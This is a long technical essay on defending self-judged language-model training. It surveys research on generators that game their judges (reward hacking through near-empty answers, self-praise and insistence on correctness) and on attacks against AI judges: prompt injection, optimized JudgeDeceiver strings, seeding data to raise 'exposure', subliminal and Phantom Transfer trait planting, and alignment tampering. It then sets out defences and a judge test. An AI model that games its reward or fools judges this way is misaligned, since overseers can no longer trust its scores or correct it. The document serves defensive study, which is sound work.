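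The rule gives up part of the benefit of test-time training, which is meant to adapt a model to the questions it receives. Having people review every prompt would often cost too much. Carlini similarly notes that unlabelled images are attractive because nobody has to examine them. One compromise is to hold back new prompts and train on only a small, reviewed sample. Agents that store lessons from their own work need a similar check, even if their weights never change.

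Using prompts from a known source isn't enough. The harmless prompts that made Khattar and colleagues' models more compliant came from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Developers should therefore also restrict majority-vote training to questions with a short, checkable answer, and use another method for open-ended instructions. If the model already has a backdoor, trusted prompts may also contain its trigger by chance, especially if the trigger is a common phrase. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that training on prompts without the trigger might weaken such a backdoor, but no one has confirmed this for language models.

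Carlini's defence could help a developer look for suspicious prompts that get through. After each pass over the data, Carlini recorded how the classifier's predictions had changed. The poisoned images mostly influenced one another, while each clean image was affected by many others. This difference separated the two perfectly in every task tested, but the defence requires training a second time without the poisoned images. A developer using majority votes could record the label of every question after each round and look for small groups of questions whose labels change one after another. This is untested on language models, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the original image defence.

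Stopping training early does not replace these measures. The most stable runs in the study by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before they collapsed, but Khattar and colleagues' models changed substantially within 250. A test at the end of training would have found nothing unusual in the run where Llama-3-8B's attack success rate peaked near step 100 and then fell back. Any checkpoint saved around that peak would still have been less safe. Developers who use self-labelling should test refusals and mathematical accuracy several times within the first hundred steps, on prompts that never enter training.

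## Stopping judged text from giving the judge orders

A majority vote counts only final answers, so a sentence addressed to the grader has no effect on it. Such a sentence can influence a model that scores written answers, because the model reads the answer in the same prompt as its instructions. Developers can separate the two with labels and dividers, but the model still processes the whole prompt as one stream of text and may not treat the answer only as material to grade. An answer that contains a claim about the score it deserves may therefore change that score.

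### Where the text comes from and what training does with it

Hostile text can reach the judge in three ways. A user can write it in a prompt. The generator can copy it from outside material, such as a web page or a tool's output. The generator can also produce it by chance during training, which reinforces it because it scores well. Vetting prompts and sources does not prevent this third way.

The source of an injection also affects how much the model learns from it. If an injection in the user's prompt adds two points to every answer's score, the group average in GRPO also rises by two points, so no answer gains an advantage. But if only one of four answers quotes a web page that contains the injection, and it scores 5 while the others score 3, that answer has an advantage of 1.73. Training then makes the whole answer more likely, including the injected text. By this arithmetic, an injection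 in the prompt does most harm when it makes the judge favour something that only some answers do, such as complying with a harmful request.

With DPO, if an injection gets the judge to choose the answer containing it, the model learns to write that injection. The text can then appear in answers to prompts the attacker never touched.

If the generator and the judge share weights, an attacker who tunes a phrase on a copy of the model has also tuned it on the judge. The phrase may not work on a judge that is a different model. This is an inference from the design, since no published test seems to compare the same injection on shared and separate judges. Zhu and colleagues did not try their score-raising prefixes with a separate judge.

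A separate judge may not offer much protection either. Raina et al. (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that raised the scores of whatever text they were added to, and the phrases also worked on judges that hadn't been used to find them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model that judged its own answers during training learned to write wrong answers that also fooled a judge from another model family.

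### Written instructions and optimized strings

The simplest attack is a sentence telling the judge which answer to prefer. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested such sentences by adding them to answers that two 3-billion-parameter judges were comparing. The verdict changed in the attacker's favour about 5% of the time, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% for random text of the same length. Strings optimized by software against the judge succeeded 31% to 32% of the time. Shuffling the words of successful strings cut the rate to about 3%, so word order mattered.

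Optimized attacks on judges go back at least to JudgeDeceiver, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*. It repeatedly changes a short string to make the judge more likely to pick the attacker's answer, whether that answer comes first or second, and tries to keep the string fluent enough to pass filters for gibberish. The attacker does not know the competing answers, so JudgeDeceiver optimizes the string against substitutes generated by another model.

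JudgeDeceiver succeeded 88% to 93% of the time against two 7-billion-parameter judges, while a handwritten sentence succeeded about 10% of the time on one and 20% on the other. The test covered only 20 questions, with a separate string for each, and the attacker had access to the judge's weights. When Maloyan and colleagues used JudgeDeceiver as a general template, without tuning it to each case, it succeeded 23% to 24% of the time.

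Injection can also work on larger judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), describes tests of four kinds of injection, with average success rates of 50% to 68% on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Plain instructions succeeded more often than one of the more elaborate attacks. These judges are now old, and the rates vary too much between studies to predict how a particular judge will behave.

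None of these experiments trained a generator on the corrupted verdicts, so they measure how often an injection would produce a wrong label but not how quickly a model would learn to write injections.

### Near-empty answers that win credit

An answer can fool a judge without giving it an order. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report noticing this when a training run collapsed. The generator had stopped solving problems and wrote only the stock phrases that usually introduce a solution. The judge, a separate model (Qwen2.5-72B), kept marking these responses correct even though its prompt included the reference answer.

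The next test used ten near-empty answers (blanks, punctuation or stock openings) on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and Llama 3 70B 80.6%. GPT-4o and Claude 4 averaged 14.6% and 12.4%, but their acceptance rates reached 53.6% and 57.7% for the worst combination of answer and question set. In the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted them less often than those with 32 or 72 billion.

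One possible reason is that the judge fills in the missing solution itself and then credits the generator for it. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a case in which a generator was supposed to propose research ideas and its judge could see the abstract of the real paper. The generator learned to submit blank templates, which the judge completed from the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward rose from near zero to near 1.0 between about the sixth and eleventh passes through the data. The researchers found the fault by reading answers with the top score, and they fixed it by changing the judge.

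### Which phrases a generator will find

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the generator produces text that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share that contain the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Their product is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

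The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO against seven separate judges. Their 14 exploit patterns included near-empty answers, claims of correctness and imitations of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). The untrained generator wrote one of these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs that started without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They therefore added the patterns to the fine-tuning data in different amounts.

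Exploitation then appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to spread in all 12, while the one with the highest false-positive rate was first in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. With 256 responses per step, a phrase that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, so it could spread. The 1.92 cutoff is specific to this setup and isn't a general safety limit.

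An attacker can raise exposure without altering the judge. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and one spread in every run. Enough empty or self-congratulatory answers in the seed data can teach the generator to try a trick that the judge already rewards, though reviewers may dismiss each answer as noise.

All the exploitation happened on hard questions, where an undeserved reward is often the only one in its group and so carries the most weight. High overall accuracy didn't protect the judges. One judge scored 97.9% on an ordinary accuracy test, yet the generator exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. The generator exploited another judge, which scored 93.3%, in only one run.

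These judges were separate models with fixed weights. The most direct evidence on a model that evaluates itself comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). Training first improved the model's reasoning, but accuracy later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insist that its answer was the only logical one, or to repeat the answer many times. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The experiment had no attacker, but it shows that a model can learn to write text that sways its own verdict.

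### Fake feedback in prompt optimization

Some developers improve a system by changing its instructions rather than its weights. In automatic prompt optimization, a language model reads a batch of questions, answers and scores, then proposes a better system prompt. An attacker who can submit questions can include text that looks like a score.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, which both answered the questions and rewrote the prompt. A separate reward model scored the answers for helpfulness. Harmful questions alone did not make the system less safe. Its attack success rate started at 7% and stayed at least two points below that throughout the 50 rounds. When the questions also carried fake scores that seemed to reward harmful answers, the rate rose by as much as 23 points. The attacker never had access to the real scores.

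The rate rose by ten points with fake scores on a smaller set of harmful questions, which made up 10% of the data. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Scoring answers for correctness instead of helpfulness produced an 18-point rise without fake scores and a 48-point rise with them.

The optimizer changes only the prompt, so a developer can read the result and undo it. In a self-judged loop, if the judge mistook fake scores for real ones, training would carry the error into the weights. This is an inference, because the real scores in this experiment came from a separate model. An optimizer can also exploit a judge's biases without an attacker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that identified which terms the judge favoured and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a paragraph full of them.

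### Comparing the defences

The tests behind these figures used different attacks and judges, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only the extracted final answer to the judge | No direct test against injections | Rejects some correct answers in the wrong format; unsuitable for essays |
| Leave the question out of the judge's prompt | Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of near-empty answers fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning | No extra computing, but many tasks need the question |
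| Mark where untrusted text begins and ends | The rise from fake feedback fell from 23 points to 7 | A few extra words per prompt |
| Penalize comments on the answer's own quality | No published figure | May favour overconfident answers |
| Train the judge on near-empty answers | Acceptance fell from 1.1% to 0.1% | 20,000 extra examples; may need repeating as weights change |
| Judge each pair in both orders | A handwritten attack fell from 18.8% to 0.2%; JudgeDeceiver still succeeded 79% to 87% of the time | Twice as much judging |
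| Ask for reasoning and take a vote of five | Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of near-empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4% | At least five times as much judging |

Extracting the answer is the best starting point for tasks with short answers, because text that never reaches the judge can't influence it. Lyu and colleagues defined their 14 patterns to exclude any response with a filled-in final answer, so a rule that gave no reward to responses without a final answer would have stopped them all, at least until the generator learned to put something in the answer field. The rule would also have rejected few correct answers. When the researchers compared a checker of this kind with a person's grading, the two disagreed on five of 200 responses, all of them correct answers in the wrong format. The extraction program should also limit the length and type of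 the answer, or an attacker could put a whole instruction in the field.

For longer answers, the judge has to read text that may be hostile, so the developer should mark where that text starts and ends. In the prompt-optimization test, marking each question as a question also kept the helpfulness score as high as it was without the attack. The test did not cover attackers who knew the markers and could imitate them. Software could use a new random marker in every prompt and remove any copy of it from the answer.

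Blocking known phrases one by one is a weak defence. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern they expected to spread, a different pattern spread in all four runs. Filters that look for unnatural text also miss many optimized strings. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, two common detection methods missed at least 70% of JudgeDeceiver's attacks.

Moonshot wrote some of Kimi K2's scoring criteria to keep the model from rewarding self-praise. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* lists a rule against opening with a compliment to the user and another against any clause that explains why the response is good or how well it meets the request. The second rule covers the kind of phrase that became dominant in the self-evaluation experiment. For tasks that require following detailed instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that claim to have complied when they haven't.

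K2 applies these rules itself, so they work only if it recognises self-praise in its own writing. Software that deleted self-praise before K2 judged the text would rely less on K2's judgement, though it might also delete legitimate content. The report acknowledges that K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should, because the rules also discourage disclaimers and expressions of doubt.

Any rules added for the judge also need protection. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that slightly edits the judge's scoring criteria. The edited criteria reduced accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, but the judge still did well on its usual benchmark, and independent evaluators rated the edited criteria above the originals. DPO then carried the bias into the trained model. Developers should control who can edit the criteria and retest the judge after every change.

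Training the judge on attacks gave the lowest false-positive rates, but most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of near-empty answers before fine-tuning on 160,000 graded responses and 1.1% afterward. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and the label "no", which reduced the rate to 0.1% and hardly changed agreement with human graders. These judges stayed fixed after training. In a self-judged loop, later updates could weaken the judge's resistance to attacks, so the developer may have to mix such examples into every round.

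When the judge compares pairs, judging each pair in both orders is worthwhile because it removed almost all of the handwritten attack's success on one judge. The developer should discard a pair if the verdict changes with the order. Randomizing the order without checking for agreement would only add noise to the labels.

Changing the wording of the judge's prompt is less well tested. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of prompt template alone can change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Rotating templates at random would therefore mix strong ones with weak ones. A developer should test several templates, discard the weak ones and rotate among the rest, so that an attacker can't tune a phrase to a single prompt.

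### A test for the judge

A developer can measure a judge's vulnerability to injections by planting harmless ones in answers already known to be bad. A plain request for a high score or a claim of correctness is enough to show whether the defences work, without any optimized strings, though a judge that passes may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

1. Collect several hundred wrong or poor answers, mostly to hard questions. People or a reliable checker should have graded them, not the judge.
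2. Make three copies of each answer. Leave one unchanged, add random text to another, and add a harmless injection of the same length to the third. Include some near-empty answers as a separate group.
3. Run every copy through the real judging process, with the same extraction, markers, instructions and sampling settings as in training. If the judge compares pairs, test both orders.
4. Subtract the average score of the random-text copies from that of the injected copies. Also count how often the injection turns a rejected answer into an accepted one, or a losing answer into a winning one, because those changes alter the training signal.
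5. Sample the generator on training prompts and count how often it writes similar text unprompted. Multiply that rate by the false-positive rate and the number of responses per step to get the exposure. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run.
6. Add the test to the fixed tests for each round, because an update may change both the judge's weaknesses and the generator's habits.

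The test needs enough answers to detect a modest effect. If random text changes 1.5% of verdicts and the injection changes 5.5%, the difference is barely distinguishable from chance with 200 answers per group but clear with 500. The developer should also read a sample of the highest-scoring training answers each round, since a test with planted phrases covers only the phrases someone thought to include.

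## Choosing a judge separate from the model in training

A judge that ignores every injection can still give bad verdicts if it shares the generator's weights and faults. Judge separation, or taking the training signal from something other than the model in training, reduces this overlap. The separate judge can be anything from an old copy of the model to a person, and the choice determines which attacks still work.

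### Degrees of separation

A model family is a group of models, such as Llama or Qwen, that one developer builds from similar designs and data. Some entries in the table are based on experiments, and others are inferred from how each kind of judge works.

| Judge | What it blocks | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different prompt | Some phrases tuned to the old judging prompt | Any backdoor or bias in the weights; the judge's decline during training | Almost none |
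| Frozen earlier copy | The judge's decline during training; poison that enters after the copy was made | Backdoors and biases already in the copy; fixed errors that the generator learns to exploit | Memory for a second model; the judge stops improving |
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | Poison that is only in the generator's fine-tuning data | Backdoors and biases in the base model | A second clean dataset and training run |
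| Model from another family | Backdoors in the generator's base model; most hidden preferences carried by scores | Poison in data that both models learned from; injections; biases that come with better answers | Hosting a second model or paying for each verdict |
| Program that checks the result | Injections, self-praise and a judge's tastes | Poisoned prompts; anything the program doesn't check | Writing the program; works only on checkable tasks |
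| Person | Triggers and strings tuned to a model | Convincing errors; dishonest annotators; biases that come with better answers | The slowest and most expensive |

A different prompt barely counts as separation, because the model in training still supplies the verdict.

Developers can also combine judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. The model could raise its scores from a judge model by praising its own predictions, so the developers had a rule-based program supply part of the reward. Self-praise did not raise the reward for the parts of a prediction that the program could check exactly.

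### What freezing the judge does

The least resource-intensive way to separate the judge from the model in training is to use a frozen copy of that model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, when the first labels were only moderately bad, a frozen copy nearly eliminated the extra loss of quality that came from feedback. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, gives another reason to freeze the judge. If the judge changes during training, the standard the generator is trained to meet keeps changing too, and developers can't easily tell which model caused an improvement.

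A frozen judge's accuracy can fall during training because the generator's answers change, even though the judge's weights do not. For this reason, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks how well a frozen judge's verdicts match the correct ones throughout training, and treats a decline as a sign of reward hacking. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same family as the model in training.

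*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an extreme case from reinforcement learning outside language models, in which an agent exploited errors in a frozen reward model. The predicted reward rose far above anything the agent could have earned, while its true performance collapsed. Only one run failed this badly, so the average result hardly changed.

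The quality of a separate judge matters too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking with separate judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When Qwen3 judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reasoned first, a stronger outside judge also gave the generator higher scores as training went on. That outside judge was another language model, though, and errors can carry over to judges from other model families and even to panels of judges.

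Freezing the judge also gives an attacker a fixed target. If the judge is an unmodified public model, anyone can download it and tune phrases to fool it before the training run begins.

### Why shared ancestry matters

A frozen copy, or another fine-tune of the same base model, starts with many of the generator's weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that this shared starting point can let a trait pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it.

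Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Software removed any sequences that broke a strict format. The researchers then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, but without the instruction. It developed a stronger preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies also passed to students in this way, both through numbers and through written reasoning that looked harmless.

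The study later appeared in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The researchers acknowledge that these preferences are simple and that more complex traits need further study.

Traits transferred mainly between copies of the same model. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, where traits transferred in both directions. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, so models with different product names may still share an origin.

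Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't cover models with different starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to the models' activations, the values a model computes as it processes text. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations in roughly one direction, and fine-tuning taught the student a similar shift. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so the traces one model leaves in the numbers it generates usually have little effect on another.

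### What weakens the effect

Subliminal learning is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that most of the signal came from the 5% to 18% of positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rephrasing the teacher's prompts mostly suppressed the effect, even when the biased teacher wrote the answers. Mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers usually suppressed it too, even though both teachers had the same preference.

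Whether traits pass to the student also depends on the training method. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, they passed under low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, but not when training updated the whole model. Plain gradient descent didn't transmit them either, because a few unusually large gradients drowned out the signal. This last result offers little protection in practice, since language-model developers normally use adaptive optimizers, which scale down such gradients.

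### From the judge's scores to the generator

In these experiments the student imitated text the teacher had written. A judge may give the generator only a score or a choice between two answers, which carries far less information than text. Two studies tested whether a hidden preference can still be transmitted through such limited feedback.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as student and judge. The neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was instructed to love a particular animal. It chose the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction, compared with a neutral instruction, and rejected the one whose probability rose least.

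The researchers then trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another with every pair reversed. If the labels carried the preference, the first student should have favoured the judge's animal more than the second did. This happened on 82% of the test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance. A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals, while a second round of imitating the chosen sequences strengthened it.

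The effect disappeared when the judge received the same instruction but had to state which of two answers it preferred. This is somewhat reassuring for loops like Yuan and colleagues', where the judge writes out a score. The risk is greater in loops that use the model's own probabilities as the reward, such as the one analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested that more exposed kind of reward with GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, given an animal preference through an instruction or fine-tuning. It rewarded each answer based on the probability it assigned to that answer. To isolate the effect of the hidden preference, Kim and Choi compared matching students trained under judges with different animal preferences.

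The preference clearly reached the students in 17 of 46 usable settings. The effects were small. A typical one made the judge's animal about 7% more likely relative to the other animal on the test questions, and in most settings the answers students actually gave did not change. In two settings, the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared.

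Their mathematics shows why the judge's ancestry matters. Let $S$ be half of the gap that training opens between the two students' preferences. In the first training step, $S$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta S\approx \eta N\,\operatorname{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $N$ is the number of answers. For each answer, $d$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores, and $k$ measures how closely the student's own weights tie reinforcing that answer to preferring the animal. $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $k$. A hidden preference transfers only if the judge's extra points happen to fall on answers with a high $k$.

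The animal preference of judges from the other family still affected their scores in 45 of the 46 settings, but it raised the scores of different answers. None of those settings showed clear transfer, and neither did any of the 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. For this attack, shared starting weights appear to matter more than a shared model family.

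Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges instructed to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of 12 settings showed a clear effect, but in two of these the student moved away from the judge's preference. No student's choices shifted towards the judge's preference by more than one percentage point.

The judge's weights stayed fixed in all these tests, so the results apply most directly to a frozen copy or another fine-tune of the same base model. Nobody seems to have measured whether the preference grows when the judge learns along with the generator.

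### A planted preference that crosses families

Choosing a judge from another family doesn't prevent every hidden transfer. Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer attack adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and short written answers, and it worked between unrelated models. After training on attack data written by Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B favoured Ronald Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 74% of the time, compared with zero for models trained on clean data. Gemma 4 12B, which comes from the same developer as the teacher, favoured him only 6% of the time, so how closely the models were related was a poor predictor of risk.

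The attack may work across model families because different models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, so faint patterns of wording that survive filtering can suggest the same subject to all of them. Number sequences leave much less room for such patterns. Draganov and colleagues have not identified which features are responsible. When they tried to reproduce the attack by shifting a teacher's activations directly, the preference transferred much less well, even though the resulting text mentioned the subject openly.

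They also made the preference depend on a trigger. They instructed the teacher to favour Reagan when rewriting the questions and Catholicism when answering them. After training, models favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that a judge can plant such a preference through scores alone. They do show two ways to undermine a separate judge. If the generator and judge learn from the same poisoned dataset, both could acquire the preference even though they belong to different model families. And if the generator later trains on critiques or example answers that the judge wrote, it could pick up the judge's preferences from that text.

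A developer can close the second route by taking only scores or choices from the judge. If training also needs written feedback, that feedback should come from a source the developer has vetted like any other supplier of training data.

### Judges favour their own answers and those of relatives

Even without an attacker, bias is another reason to avoid a closely related judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how language models ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

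Judges still favoured their own answers when the names of the models that wrote them were hidden, and showing the names slightly reduced this bias. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken it. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. The most likely explanation is that they prefer a familiar kind of answer, so anonymizing the answers won't solve the problem.

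A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then had the same large models judge the fine-tuned ones, and measured how far the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the rates two judges gave that student. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the first judge's rate is 20% above the average.

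The table shows how this bias varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers. The figures are for Mistral 7B students and the GPT and Gemini judges.

| Relationship | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Training answers from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series in the same family | 2.8% |

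The bias was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the student learned from the large model's preferences through DPO rather than by imitating its answers. This is another reason to train on a judge's choices rather than its text.

Judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style cut one pair's bias from 17.5% to 9.0%. This could also remove differences in clarity that the judge is supposed to reward.

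Fine-tuning a judge on different data does not fully remove what it learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured. The researchers traced these differences to the pretrained models and found that they persisted in reward models trained on the same preference data. A judge fine-tuned from the same base model as the generator is therefore likely to share some of the generator's biases.

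The most direct comparison of judges comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine sets of questions with known answers. They measured how much a judge helps by its gain, the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the generator's accuracy before any filtering. If the generator is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the gain is

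$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}-a$$

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 50%, meaning it also accepts half of the wrong answers, then 73% of the accepted answers are right. Lowering the false-positive rate to 20% raises that share to 87%.

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. Training Qwen models to reason better strengthened this tendency, although it also made them more useful as judges of other families. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

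The choice of judge mattered most for mathematics and logic, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. It mattered less for factual questions, since a judge that doesn't know a fact can't check it. Lu and colleagues used the verdicts to filter finished answers, so we can still only infer how much a cross-family judge helps in a training loop.

### When the biased answers are also the better ones

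The main limit of using a separate judge is that even an unbiased one can strengthen a bias in the model being trained. Suppose the model promotes a brand in most of its good answers but not in its poor ones. A judge that doesn't favor the brand will still choose the good answers, and training will then reinforce the promotion along with the quality.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to have this problem. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of the model's answers were helpful and repeatedly mentioned AI, while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

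When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet only the chosen answer contained the word in 41.2% of the preference pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to about 100%, both with DPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns from a separate reward model. Answer quality also rose, so a developer who checked only quality would have thought the run had succeeded.

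Replacing the model judge with human annotators would not have stopped the attack, because people made the same choices. In a survey, 20 participants picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The word appeared only in the best answer in 36% of cases and only in the worst in 1.3%.

Hahm and colleagues also tried four independent reward models, Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM. All four gave higher scores to answers without the word when the content was similar. But when they picked the best of several answers from the biased model, the share of chosen answers containing the word rose with the number of answers to choose from. This test selected finished answers and didn't train the generator on the scores. The evidence that an unbiased outside judge can spread the bias through training comes from the GPT-4.1 experiment.

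A trigger wasn't necessary. In a version without one, 45.4% of single answers contained the word. A judge that always picked an answer with the word when one was available would raise that share to 70% with two independent answers and 91% with four. With a reward model trained on that model's own ranked answers, the measured share was 65.0% with two answers, 81.6% with four and 97.2% with 16.

The researchers deliberately trained the model to have both the bias and the gap in quality. The poor answers were very poor because the instructions for writing them called for harmful advice. When the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised the bias from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the bias did not increase. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces such a link between bias and quality, but an attacker who can poison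 the answering examples could try to create one.

If a planted behaviour reliably comes with better answers, even a sound judge won't suppress it, so keeping the answering data separate from the judging data doesn't stop this attack.

The resulting preference data are also dangerous to other models. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on an ordinary preference dataset mixed with biased pairs. When biased pairs made up 5% of the data, the bias grew about as much as it did with the original dataset. They tried only 3% and 5%, so this threshold is rough. In a separate test with the full biased dataset, Qwen3-4B, which had no link between bias and quality, increased its use of the word from 10.0% to 21.4% of its answers.

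### Why the attempted remedies fell short

Each remedy that Hahm and colleagues tried either left the bias in place or lost much of the improvement in quality. In one, they trained a new reward model after each round on answers from the latest generator. The bias still grew quickly for three rounds. By the fifth it grew much less, because almost all the new answers contained the favoured word and comparing them no longer rewarded it, but quality also improved more slowly.

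They also tested three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With InfoRM and RRM, the bias peaked at 59% and 67%, and the trained models beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With WARM, the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons, but the bias reached 100%.

WARM averages the weights of several reward models, much like the merging that removed most of the backdoor from Tong and colleagues' judges. Averaging can dilute a fault that differs between models, but here every reward model had learned the same link between the word and quality, so averaging could not dilute it.

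Hahm and colleagues detect the attack by looking for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups, one with higher rewards. Their method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you". However, when used to detect individual triggered prompts, the method had a false-positive rate of 56%.

Testing the judge on pairs of answers that differ in only one feature would also miss this attack, because the judge passes that test. Developers should instead count how often each word, brand or opinion appears in chosen answers and in rejected ones. In this experiment, that count would have made the gap between 41.2% and 0.12% obvious. If developers find a suspicious feature, they could try to repair the data by writing a version of each good answer without it and adding pairs that mark the clean version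 as chosen. That would teach the model that the feature is not what made the answer good, though Hahm and colleagues did not test this repair.

### Choosing and protecting a judge

The degree of separation should match the threat. A frozen copy of the starting checkpoint is enough if the developer trusts that checkpoint and mainly wants to stop errors from feeding back into the judge. If outsiders supplied some of the generator's fine-tuning data, the developer should train the judge on different data. If the base model itself might contain a backdoor, the judge should come from another model family. If the answers might contain hostile text, a program should check the results where the task allows it. Human review of every answer is too expensive, but it is worth paying for on a sample of the decisions where an error would do the most harm.

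Before adopting a judge, the developer should check its lineage, including its starting checkpoint and any models whose output it was trained on. Family labels aren't reliable enough for this. Lu and colleagues, for instance, count a base model and its further-trained version as separate families. The developer should also compare the hashes and suppliers in the judge's and generator's provenance records. An attacker could reach both models through any shared source.

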